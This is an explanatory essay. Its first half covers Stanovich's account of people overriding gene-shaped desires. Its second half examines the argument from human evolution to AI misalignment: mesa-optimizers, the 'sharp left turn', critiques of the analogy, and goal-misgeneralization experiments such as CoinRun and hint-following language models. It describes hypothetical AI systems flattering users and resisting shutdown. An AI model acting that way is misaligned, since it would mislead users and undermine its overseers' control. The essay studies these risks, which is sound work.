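In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, an interview he gave some twenty years after the book, Stanovich says that the defining feature of the slower system is "decoupling", which means keeping an imagined situation separate from one's beliefs about the real one. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone doesn't come to believe that bananas make calls. Similarly, Ruth can imagine a year of refusing cake and a year of eating it, and compare them, without forgetting that she is at a party and has done neither. Decoupling takes effort, and Stanovich suggests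 that this effort kept our ancestors from spending dangerously long periods detached from their surroundings.

If Ruth then refuses the cake, her analytic thinking has overridden her craving. She might also try to resist and fail, or not bother to think about it.

The fourth step is that she has reason to refuse. Refusing fits what she wants for herself, and she has no reason to give in to the craving just because it once helped to spread genes. Stanovich accepts that people exist because their ancestors were good vehicles for genes, but denies that this obliges anyone to remain one. The philosopher David Hull preferred to call organisms "interactors", since "vehicle" makes them sound passive. Stanovich agrees that Hull's word is more accurate, but keeps "vehicle" because he wants readers to find the idea disturbing enough to change how they think.

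### Wanting to want something

The argument so far assumes that Ruth's own goal is to stay healthy. But she also wants the cake, and it isn't obvious why that desire is any less hers.

Cognitive scientists often judge actions by what they call instrumental rationality. *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009) defines this simply as behaving so that you get what you most want with the resources you have. By that standard, someone who wanted cake more than anything else would be perfectly rational to eat as much of it as they could get. A drug addict with a reliable supplier could be rational too. Stanovich thinks this standard is too low, because people can also evaluate their desires.

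He relies here on a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt about second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Ruth has a first-order desire for the cake and a second-order desire not to want it. Frankfurt used the word "wantons" for creatures that have desires but no second-order desires, and so don't care which desires they have.

*Stanovich on CEV*, an online post, quotes a long passage on this from one of Stanovich's later books. His example is John, who wants to smoke but would prefer not to want to. John can then ask which preference matters more to him. If it is the wish to be free of the desire, he has an additional reason to join a programme for quitting or stay out of smoky bars. If it is smoking, he may do nothing about his habit, and over time he may stop wishing he were different. Either way, his desires conflict less. Stanovich calls this "rational integration",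 a term he takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick.

People who are trying to change their desires can behave less consistently than animals that never try. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a reward, and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, describes a version for chimpanzees, who nearly always made selfish offers and accepted almost anything above zero. People often reject low offers as unfair. In 2013 Stanovich argued that such findings aren't paradoxical, because choosing consistently is easier with a simpler mind in a simpler world. A chimpanzee that accepts one raisin out of ten presumably just wants the raisin, while a person who turns down one pound out of ten may want the pound but also want not to be someone who puts up with insults.

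Zilhão thinks Stanovich's account is untenable and that the whole debate confuses several meanings of "rational". Following the biologist Alex Kacelnik, he distinguishes between having an organized set of beliefs and desires, choosing consistently to maximize expected utility, and maximizing fitness. The chimpanzees' choices look rational in the second sense if raisins are all they want, but the game doesn't measure their fitness or show that they are better than people at getting what they would want if they thought about it.

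### Repairing a ship at sea

A person's highest-order desire doesn't always deserve to win. According to *Stanovich on CEV*, philosophers have tended to treat it as the person's true self, but Stanovich disagrees. He uses an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. Sailors with rotten planks in their ship would ideally bring it ashore, but if they can't, they have to stand on some of the planks while they replace others. This can work, although the planks they stand on may be rotten too.

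Ruth's wish not to want cake could itself be one she should reject. She may want to avoid diabetes, or years of advertising may have convinced her that women ought to be thin. She could ask herself whether she would still refuse the cake if it had no effect on her weight. Her answer will depend on other things she believes and wants, such as her trust in her doctor and her hope of seeing her grandchildren grow up. She can't examine everything at once, but she can examine those later.

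Sometimes the automatic response is the one to keep. Blackmore reports Stanovich's example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery and feels guilty because everyone around him has taught him that it is wrong. Most readers want Huck to act on his sympathy for Jim. According to Stanovich, Huck absorbed his society's view of slavery without examining it. So we can't apply Stanovich's theory simply by ranking reflection above feeling.

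*Rebelling against our genes*, a 2007 review, praises the book for explaining why there is no easy rule about which desires should have priority. It also defends economists, whom Stanovich accuses of refusing to criticize first-order desires. According to the review, economists resist the idea that one person is a better authority than another on what the other should want. Stanovich's method is compatible with this objection if Ruth examines her own desires. It would not entitle her doctor or a psychologist to overrule her because her love of cake is left over from the Pleistocene.

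### Linda the bank teller

Stanovich applies the same distinction to reasoning. In experiments, people make systematic mistakes about logic and probability. According to *Ending the Rationality Wars*, some psychologists concluded that people are hopeless at reasoning about probability, and evolutionary psychologists were among their most energetic opponents.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised one of the best-known tasks. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, that she studied philosophy, and that as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then rank eight statements about her by probability. One is that she is a bank teller, and another is that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

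About 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's participants ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable. When Stanovich and his colleague Richard West gave the task to 150 people, 121 of them did the same. These 121 had averaged 82 points lower on the SAT, an American university admissions test, than the 29 who avoided the mistake. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who avoided the mistake would have about a 70% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen person who made it.

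Stanovich and West used results like this to defend the textbook answer. They argued that if this answer rested on the wrong standard, it would be odd for the most able people to be the most likely to give it.

Critics replied that the participants may have been answering a different question. In ordinary conversation, people assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning things, so after so much detail about Linda's politics, "Linda is a bank teller" can sound like "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist". When Tversky and Kahneman changed the statement to say that she was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, the error rate dropped from 85% to 57%, so most people still made the mistake. The mistake is also less common when the question is about numbers of people in a group, and Stanovich and West found that the ability gap then largely disappeared.

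Cosmides and Tooby object to the standard, arguing that nothing is rational or irrational except in relation to some goal, and that the goals of modern logicians and statisticians had no part in shaping the mind. They compare the experiments to sodium street lamps. A green car looks green at noon and at sunset but brown under a sodium lamp, because human vision evolved in sunlight. Questions about the probability of a single event may be similarly unnatural, since our ancestors would have learned about probabilities by counting what happened around them.

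DeKay, Haselton and Kirkpatrick, in *Reversing figure and ground in the rationality debate*, also argue that selection shaped people to draw useful conclusions, which needn't be logical. They appeal to error management theory, which holds that selection can favour a biased judgement if one kind of mistake reduces fitness more than another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shape in the grass is a snake, a bite reduces fitness by 100 units, and jumping away reduces it by 1. Staying put reduces fitness by 10 units on average, so jumping is better even though the shape probably isn't a snake.

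### Adaptive but irrational

Stanovich can accept nearly all of this. He thinks a response can have been adaptive for our ancestors and still be irrational for the person who makes it today. He titles one section "Modern Society as a Sodium Vapor Lamp", according to the publisher's list of contents, turning the evolutionary psychologists' own comparison against them. Someone looking for a green car under street lamps needs to allow for the light, and knowing that human vision works well in sunlight doesn't help them much.

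Modern life often requires people to ignore context and stick to the literal meaning of words. A traveller who feels that death in a terrorist attack is more likely than death from any cause might pay more for insurance that covers less. The traveller loses money even though the feeling may come from a way of thinking that is excellent for understanding stories and conversations.

In *The Robot's Rebellion*, a 2006 review of the book, Walter doubts that the evolutionary half of this explanation works. A taste for fat could clearly have helped to spread genes, but it is much less clear how genes could benefit if someone misjudges Linda, or prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The theory about conversation offers an answer for Linda, and error management might explain some other biases, but each mistake would need its own evidence. Stanovich's conclusion doesn't depend on that evidence, because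 the traveller's choice is bad for the traveller whether the underlying habit was an adaptation, a by-product or a limit on what brains can do.

The evidence about ability is also weaker than it looks. The SAT rewards people for reading questions literally and ignoring what a speaker might have meant, so it may partly measure the same skill as the Linda problem. The most able participants also don't always give the textbook answer. In another task, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Participants estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the disease. Of 1,000 people, one will be a true positive and about 50 false positives, so the answer is about 2%. Stanovich and West found that people who answered over 90% had higher ability than those who answered under 10%.

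They took this pattern as a possible sign that the textbook standard doesn't suit the problem. It could also show that able people can be wrong, since the calculation is correct if the facts are as stated. Either way, test scores can't establish what it is rational to think.

High cognitive ability may not help Ruth much either. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.55 between cognitive ability and skills such as probabilistic and scientific reasoning. The correlation with temporal discounting, which is how much people devalue rewards they have to wait for, is fairly low. Ruth faces this kind of choice when she weighs cake now against health in fifteen years.

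### Genes without interests

An obvious objection to Stanovich's argument is that talk of genes' interests is only shorthand, so people have nothing to rebel against.

Stanovich says that a gene's success means only an increase in its share among competing genes, so his argument can be restated without the metaphor. Selection kept mechanisms that increased the share of certain genes in past conditions, whether or not they were good for the people who had them. Some of these mechanisms may therefore work against those people, so Ruth shouldn't assume that her craving is good for her just because it is natural.

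This more modest version is more convincing. It gives Ruth a reason to examine her craving, but not to reject it. Her love for her children is just as much a product of selection, and she would be foolish to suppress it for that reason. The reason against eating the cake is that it conflicts with other things she cares about, and she could have discovered that conflict without knowing any biology.

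A related objection is that analytic thinking is an adaptation too. If reflection evolved because it helped to spread genes, then using it to plan a life might be just another way of spreading them. In *Rational distinctions and adaptations*, a commentary on Stanovich and West's work, Over and Evans (2001) report Stanovich and West's view that the main function of the slower system concerns personal rather than evolutionary rationality. That is hard to accept if "function" means what selection favoured the system for. Selection would not have built a resource-intensive ability to reason because it helped people in ways that harmed their descendants.

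If "function" means what the system does for people now, there is no difficulty. Hands presumably evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and people use them to play the piano. Ruth can likewise think about whether she wants to live to 90 using an ability that once helped foragers plan a hunt.

A better reason for caution is that evolved reflection may be biased. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved to produce and evaluate arguments meant to persuade people, which would explain why people so readily find support for what they already think. If so, Ruth may easily find reasons why this particular slice doesn't count. Stanovich's argument depends on reflection correcting people's desires reasonably often, and the fact that reflection evolved doesn't guarantee that it will.

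### Why take the person's side?

Blackmore, who ended her own book on the subject with the words "there is no one to rebel", accepts most of Stanovich's description of the human situation. But she is puzzled that he wants rational reform to favour the vehicle, since he denies that an inner self is in charge of the brain. In her view, someone could just as rationally put the planet's ecosystems first, or the survival of human genes, or great works of science and literature.

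Part of this objection depends on what "the vehicle" means. If it means a body that should live as long and as comfortably as possible, Blackmore is right that nothing forces anyone to put it first. A woman who gives a kidney to her brother, or risks prison to protect a forest, isn't making a mistake. But if siding with the person means acting on what the person cares about after reflection, someone who cares most about forests can do that by protecting them.

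Caring about descendants can also be a person's own goal. A man who decides after careful thought that he wants eight children would be pursuing his own goal, even though it happens to suit his genes. Stanovich argues that people needn't treat genetic fitness as a goal if they don't already care about it, but his argument gives them no general reason to act against it.

Her point about the self is harder to answer. If Ruth's brain contains a craving and a wish to be rid of it, but no self in charge of either, it isn't clear why the wish is more truly hers than the craving. Stanovich has to answer that the wish fits better with the rest of what she wants. His standard is then coherence, and people with coherent desires can still want terrible things. A miser who cared only about money, and was glad to, would have perfectly integrated desires. Stanovich would presumably invite the miser to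 keep examining them, but any criticism would have to start from something else the miser cared about, and there might be nothing else.

The repairs can also change someone's values so much that their earlier self would have objected. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich cites a 2024 article by Tubert and Tiehen, who argue that an artificial intelligence able to evaluate its own desires as people do might also make choices that left it with very different values from those it started with.

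### Ideas that spread for their own sake

People who escape their genes' influence may still be influenced by their culture. Dawkins proposed the word "meme" for a unit of culture, such as a tune or a belief, that spreads from person to person as genes spread from parent to child. Walter describes the difficulty this creates for Stanovich. An idea can spread because it is catchy, or because it discourages people from questioning it, even if it is false or harms those who believe it. Someone who overrides a craving to follow such an idea is controlled by the idea instead of by their genes. Prospect mentions advertising that persuades people to pay twice as much for a branded product that is no better than the unbranded one.

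Memes, like genes, have no interests, and it is often hard to say where one meme ends and another begins. But Stanovich's argument depends only on the claim that an idea's popularity doesn't show that it is good for the people who hold it.

In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich says that the main arguments of his book have held up well, and he still thinks that people need decoupling to pursue their own goals. But he now puts more emphasis on how well the automatic processes usually work. He says that the great majority of their responses are rational and that problems arise mainly in "hostile" environments, where the usual cues mislead people, sometimes because somebody has arranged them to. A party with a table full of cake is mildly hostile, and a supermarket that puts sweets beside the till is more so.

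He also gives more weight to knowledge. Walter had complained that nobody learns probability just by exercising their analytic skills, and that taking a class works better. Stanovich now stresses that overriding a mistaken response often requires rules and facts a person has already learned, and that these can become automatic with enough practice. Ruth's refusal depends on knowing what sugar does to someone in her condition, and after a year of saying no, she may no longer need to think about it.

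Stanovich calls harmful ideas "contaminated mindware" and doubts that lessons in logic can do much about them. He finds that myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what one already believes, is unrelated to intelligence. He advises people to be especially suspicious of beliefs they acquired in childhood, before they could evaluate them, and to ask whether a belief could be shown to be false and whether it is consistent with their other beliefs.

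People also pick up those tests from others, so like Neurath's sailors, who repair their ship at sea, they must rely on some acquired ideas while examining others. The tests also work better for factual beliefs than for ideals. Someone can check whether sugar raises the risk of diabetes, but no observation could show that "two children are enough" is false. A couple can only judge how well that ideal fits with the other things they want.

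This complicates sense (c) of divergence, in which people know that their behaviour lowers their fitness and endorse it anyway. If Richerson and Boyd are right about prestige, a couple who feel that they have freed themselves from their genes by deciding against children may have picked up the ideal of a long education and a small family from teachers and colleagues, without asking whether it suited them. By Stanovich's standard, they would need to examine that ideal as carefully as any longing for a baby. Another couple might examine both and decide to have five children, and that choice would be just as much their own.

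## The argument from human evolution to the goals of other optimized systems

Stanovich treats the gap between what spread our genes and what we want as an opportunity for people. Writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, find the same gap worrying. Developers train an AI system by reinforcing some behaviour and discouraging the rest, which puts them roughly where natural selection was, and the system might end up with goals they never intended. The argument goes like this:

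1. Natural selection optimized humans for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness.
3. Training an AI system resembles natural selection in the ways that matter.
4. So a trained AI system may not pursue what its training rewarded.

People draw both a weak and a strong conclusion from the divergence between human goals and genetic fitness. The weak one is that a selection criterion need not become the goal of the system it selects. The strong one is that advanced AI systems will have goals so far from what their developers wanted that the result will be disastrous. One example is enough to establish the weak conclusion, but the strong one also needs reasons to expect that divergence is normal and that it will badly harm people.

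### From a 2007 essay to a 2025 book

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, asks in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter* why people have any motive besides inclusive fitness, given that human brains can understand the idea. Part of his answer is that nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and inclusive fitness is even more abstract.

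Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced general terms for this comparison in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A base optimizer searches among possible systems and keeps those that score well on some measure, called the base objective. Sometimes a system it finds is also an optimizer, which searches among possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call such a system a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective. A bottle cap is the result of a designer's search for a good way to keep water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does no searching itself. In human evolution, natural selection is the base optimizer, and human brains are mesa-optimizers that can decide against having children.

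Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to find the door in a maze. If every door in training is red, "go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same reward, and researchers can tell which goal the program learned only by testing it in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison with evolution as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. An existence proof supports only the weak conclusion.

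The AI safety researcher Nate Soares came much closer to the strong conclusion in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point work well far outside the situations it was trained in, much as people reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, but that its good behaviour will not carry over. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they didn't start doing these things for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms. Soares calls the corresponding moment in AI development a "sharp left turn".

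Yudkowsky and Soares used the comparison again in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* presents it as their answer to the natural assumption that repeatedly selecting friendly responses will produce friendly AI systems. The book's online supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* starts with the example of squirrels. Those with an urge to hide nuts survived more winters, although they plausibly didn't know that this would provide food later. On this view, training also tends to strengthen whatever drive most easily produces good results at the time, such as an urge to flatter users.

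In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Soares emphasizes the role of technology. He says that enjoying sweet and fatty food once led people to eat healthily, but the small difference between eating for pleasure and eating healthily became a big one when people could make Oreos and Doritos. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases it as arguing that you can predict little about what a mind will want in other conditions from knowing how selection shaped it, so it would have been very hard to foresee that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception.

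### What selection optimized people for

The argument only requires that natural selection and AI training both keep some variants and discard others by a consistent measure. Some critics object that natural selection has no goals, but this is a weak objection because the procedure that adjusts an AI system during training has none either.

Whether selection has a consistent measure is more debatable. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight thinks it does, because someone who is brilliant at making attractive people laugh but never has children won't spread the genes behind that talent. But dynomight also points readers to Kaj Sotala, who argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself the target.

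For example, dark moths became more common around Manchester when pollution gave them better camouflage. Suppose that dark moths left 12 offspring for every 10 that light moths left while the trees were sooty, and that the numbers reversed when the air cleared. The favoured moths had a 20% fitness advantage in both periods, but selection made the population darker in the first and lighter in the second. "Selection for dark wings" is therefore a more informative description of the first period than "selection for fitness".

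If we describe human evolution in the same way, selection favoured wanting food, sex, friends, status and children. People still want all of these, so their goals have hardly diverged from what selection favoured. We might then expect that an AI system trained throughout to do one thing would keep doing it.

A defender of the original argument can reply that a consistent measure may favour different traits at different times. A chess program that trains against improving opponents has to change its tactics, but it is still scored on whether it wins. In both of the moths' environments, the variant that spread was the one that left more descendants.

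Choosing the target afterwards also makes it too easy to declare success. People now spend hours watching short videos on their phones, and dynomight points out that it would be silly to conclude that evolution did well at getting people to watch short videos. A fair test uses only sub-goals that mattered for reproduction over a long period. Dynomight rates how strongly modern people still pursue such goals on a scale from 0 to 10, giving status 10, physical needs 9.5, parenting 7 and friendship 6, with an average of 8.2 over seven goals. Dynomight says the scores are invented, but most people would probably agree that these desires have survived modern life fairly well.

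People seem attached to the sub-goals, but achieving them no longer ensures genetic fitness. A man can have friends, status and a happy marriage while never donating to a sperm bank, which would give him far more descendants. A developer who trains an AI system to earn users' approval could face the same difficulty. The system might keep pursuing approval in every new situation, which would be good only if approval was what the developer should have rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of choosing the right objective outer alignment, and the problem of getting the system to adopt that objective inner alignment. Sotala's description of humans is much more reassuring about inner alignment than about outer alignment.

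### Counting humans as a success

There are more than eight billion people, which seems to count against the claim that humans have lost interest in reproducing. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was an enormous success as measured by genetic fitness. Cannell adds that if intelligence commonly led species to stop reproducing, we should find traces of earlier cases, such as ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or by ancient relatives of elephants.

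The missing ruins are weak evidence. Perhaps very few species became intelligent enough to build cities, and anyone who asks the question must belong to a species that hasn't died out. Humans have also had reliable contraception for only a few generations, and population size isn't the same as fitness, which is relative.

More importantly, we can't infer what people pursue from the size of the population. There are more than 20 billion chickens, but that isn't evidence that chickens are trying to spread their genes. The argument depends only on divergence in sense (a), where fitness is not the goal the mind represents, and people could diverge in that sense even if every family had ten children.

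*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* bases a better version of the objection on what people want. People could have protected sex all their lives, but many stop using contraception to have a baby, and some go through difficult fertility treatment. A reply below the essay compares humanity to an AI system built to make paperclips that makes a few million and then gets distracted by YouTube. Its maker might be disappointed, but this would be much better than the system destroying everything to make more paperclips.

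One commenter replies with the sperm-bank argument. Another says that wanting children is one of the motives that evolution cobbled together because they used to work. This commenter adds that it often leads people to devote great care to one or two children when having many more would spread more genes. That seems right, and it makes the desire for children a proximate goal like the others.

Soares replies in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) that people regularly trade fitness for other things. Suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating device that was better at finding safe places with plenty of food. They would also compensate for any loss in your attractiveness to partners. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but most people would refuse without needing to count their expected grandchildren.

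Soares also asks whether parents would mind if their children moved from bodies with genomes to computers. This test is less convincing. The online essay *the evolution argument sucks* (2026) argues that selection acts on inherited traits, whatever physical material carries them. An animal that filled its cells with extra copies of its DNA but had no offspring would be an evolutionary failure. If the digital children could pass on their parents' traits, the parents might not have lost any fitness. Adoption is a simpler example, since adopted children don't inherit their adoptive parents' traits.

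The same essay suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have led to fewer people, because our other interests helped produce industrial civilization and the population growth that followed. A commenter objects that nobody could measure this, whereas anyone can see that people today have far more babies than they would by chance and far fewer than they could. The commenter would probably call an AI system misaligned if it met its training objective to a similar degree.

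### Learning within a lifetime

Critics have argued more successfully against the claim that training an AI resembles natural selection. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that human evolution involved learning at two levels. Selection changed genes, which specified how brains learn and what they find rewarding. Each person then formed their own values by learning from experience, and selection could not intervene to correct them. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training AI, is more like a person learning than a species evolving, because it makes many small adjustments directly to the numbers that determine how the network behaves.

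According to Pope, the two levels also explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection takes a single step. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. If culture preserved even one ten-thousandth of what people learned, knowledge could build up about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers don't discard learning on nearly that scale, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar leap from AI systems.

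Pope also rejects the idea that foragers are like an AI system in training and city-dwellers are like the trained system in use. A woman born in Seoul learns from the city from birth, rather than growing up as a forager and moving there as an adult. She and a forager are therefore more like two systems trained on different data than one system that encountered something new after training. We can infer little from differences in their behavior about how a trained AI system will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

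This objection works well for values that people learn, such as wanting a career, but less well for sexual desire or the taste for sugar. The woman in Seoul has these largely because of inherited mechanisms that contraception and cheap sweets haven't changed. In these cases, an old mechanism is operating in a new environment, as when jewel beetles are attracted to beer bottles.

Pope instead proposes comparing AI training with learning in a single human life, where the brain's reward system acts as the training signal. This comparison provides billions of lives to study rather than one species. But the weak conclusion still holds, because people don't simply pursue whatever activates their reward systems. A commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* observes that neuroscientists know how to stimulate those systems directly but don't do it to themselves.

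The comparison makes divergence look less alarming. A man who has come to love his daughter wouldn't trade her for an electrode that gave him more pleasure. His goal has diverged from reward, but predictably, towards someone who was part of his rewarding experiences. If AI systems learn in a similar way, developers might be able to influence what the systems value by choosing the systems' experiences carefully.

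In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution is not a great analogy but is still mostly pessimistic. He thinks the disagreement depends partly on how much AI systems will learn on their own and how much under supervision. Pope's objection is strongest for systems whose developers watch and correct them throughout. Pope accepts that a system that kept refining its own training data would be riskier, because feedback could carry it away from human values, but considers the risk manageable.

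### The missing concept

The human case would also be less worrying for AI if people didn't evolve a desire for inclusive fitness because their ancestors had no concept of it. Selection can only favour a motive that some individuals already have, and no forager could have had this one. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that early humans couldn't learn about DNA from anything they saw or heard, so their genes would have had to supply an innate model of it. Genes can much more easily make people care about food or pain, which people experience directly.

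A large language model, by contrast, has usually learned from a huge amount of text about kindness and honesty before developers start training it to behave well. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches Could be Used* considers whether such training could produce reliably good systems. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training.) In the discussion of the post, its author argues that evolution had no simple way to strengthen a desire for fitness, but that training might be able to find a model's existing concept of kindness and strengthen it.

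A commenter replies that our ancestors did have the concept of a grandchild. Wanting as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have been a much better guide to fitness than the motives people ended up with, yet it didn't become the dominant human goal. The commenter feels slightly happier imagining two grandchildren than none, but feels worse imagining a hundred.

Having the concept therefore isn't enough, and the commenter suggests several possible obstacles. Working out how each friendship would affect the number of one's grandchildren takes a lot of thought, and foragers may not have been good enough at long-term planning. Selection also had to build on existing motives, and genes may have no simple way to make one particular idea more attractive. This last obstacle should be smaller in AI training, because genes affect ideas only indirectly, by building a brain that then has to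 learn them. Training might still tend to build on whatever already works.

Wanting grandchildren may also have made little difference to genetic fitness before reliable contraception, as noted earlier. If so, selection never strongly favoured this extra desire, and we can infer little from its weakness about how hard it would be to instil a goal that training consistently rewards.

Something similar could happen in AI training. If a system already gets nearly perfect ratings by saying what users like to hear, training puts little pressure on it to develop real concern for them, even if it understands what concern is. The outcome depends on whether the developers include situations in which flattery and concern lead to different answers, and whether they can tell which answer is better.

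### From different goals to disastrous ones

Even if AI systems acquire goals their developers didn't intend, it takes more argument to show that the result will be a disaster. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares says it should be uncontroversial that people aren't literally maximizing fitness, but that it is much more controversial whether the future would go badly if AI systems valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness. Soares thinks it would go badly, because small mismatches grow when a capable system pushes its goals to extremes.

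Soares's 2022 essay adds an argument that doesn't come from evolution. AI systems can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately from many different tasks, so Soares expects them to become generally capable by many routes. He argues that nothing comparable pulls their goals towards what people want. If he is right, the strong conclusion is much more plausible, but the fact that humans use condoms doesn't establish that he is. The first commenter on the essay asks why AI systems wouldn't become good at science well before they began to pursue goals coherently enough to resist being shut down.

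The human case also depends on averaging over many people. Suppose one adult in five wants no children. The species continues because the other four have some. But if one adult, chosen at random, decided for everyone, there would be a one-in-five chance of no next generation. Cannell's success story is therefore more reassuring about a world with many AI systems whose goals differ than about one where a single system gains control. A million copies of the same model might count as a single system, since they could all share the same unusual goal.

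Having many AI systems could bring a different danger. dynomight worries that if the systems learn from one another, the ideas that spread most widely among them might be ones that encourage copying, regardless of what developers trained the systems to want.

*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* describes it as encouraging that human goals diverged from genetic fitness in a pleasant direction. People adopt children, protect tigers and send malaria nets to strangers. The essay acknowledges, though, that humans are bound to find human values appealing. One commenter points out that people are much less nice to weaker creatures than to each other, as the small number of vegans suggests. That is a troubling precedent if AI systems become much more powerful than we are.

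### How much one case can support

Humans are a counterexample to the claim that optimizing a system for something always makes the system want that thing. They are a counterexample even if Pope is right about the two levels of learning, because the claim is about optimization in general.

A single case is much weaker evidence of how often divergence happens. Suppose we start by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After observing one case of divergence, our best estimate would be about 67%, with a 90% chance that the true rate is between 22% and 97%. Even this assumes that human evolution is a fair sample of the processes we want to know about, which Pope disputes. Adding squirrels and beetles to the sample wouldn't help much, since the same process produced them and they have no concept of fitness either.

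The comparison is also a poor guide to which safety methods will work. The first commenter on Soares's 2022 essay says that any solution will have to exploit some difference between evolution and AI development, so pointing to the similarity isn't enough. Soares accepts that people have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee the problem and adjust the training, but he isn't hopeful about current proposals.

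*The evolution argument sucks* accepts the weak conclusion but says evolution can't support much more. It compares the argument to estimating the casualties in a particular war from the average for all wars. That might be reasonable if we knew nothing else, but almost any direct information about the war would be more useful. The essay says evolution may have been a sensible part of a best guess about AI in 2005, but researchers can now train AI systems and see how they behave in new situations.

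One commenter replies that the argument doesn't depend on human evolution, which is only one illustration of it. Many different internal mechanisms can produce the same good behaviour in training, as in the maze with red doors, so that behaviour doesn't show which mechanism a system has or what it will do elsewhere. But knowing that many mechanisms are possible doesn't tell us which ones training tends to produce. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the same dispute, a character named Simplicia objects that developers train systems for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. The maze program might reliably learn to look for either doors or red things, and painting the doors blue would show which.

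## What trained AI systems show about training objectives and learned goals

Several teams have run experiments much like the maze with blue doors. Simple game-playing programs often learn to follow a cue that accompanied reward, much as a beetle does. Language models can do this too, but unlike human foragers, who didn't know about genetic fitness, they can also learn that something is grading them.

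### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used the game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to study reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the program learned to get there reliably.

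The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) gives figures for a similar program trained on 100,000 levels. It got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. A character running to the right often bumps into the coin, and the trained program may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

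The researchers intended the agent to get the coin, but going right earned the same points in every training level, so training did not favour the intended goal. Likewise, before contraception, wanting sex and wanting children had much the same effect on reproduction, so selection did little to favour one over the other.

It is hard to say exactly what the program had learned. When Langosco and colleagues tried an end wall that the character could pass through, the character kept going right all 114 times it reached one. But the part of the program that estimated future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. So the program had learned two substitutes for the coin, moving right in its behaviour and reaching the wall in its reward estimates. It may not have had a goal in Tooby and Cosmides's sense, since a habit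 of moving right and jumping when necessary could produce much the same behaviour.

In another game, the program earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the program still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. The keys resemble what Irons called intermediate goals, which people keep pursuing even when they no longer lead to children.

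Unlike natural selection, a developer who notices the problem can change the training. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the program's behaviour. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the program to find coins anywhere. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, however, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the program stopped relying on location.

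### Following hints

Language models can also learn to follow a cue. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6, that came with a suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the suggestion was right between models. In a later test, the models whose suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion, while those whose suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time ignored them.

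When a question has four possible answers, a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, but one that is right half the time is useful to a model that is bad at arithmetic. Similarly, the sexual avoidance of childhood companions that Westermarck proposed increases genetic fitness only if those companions are kin often enough.

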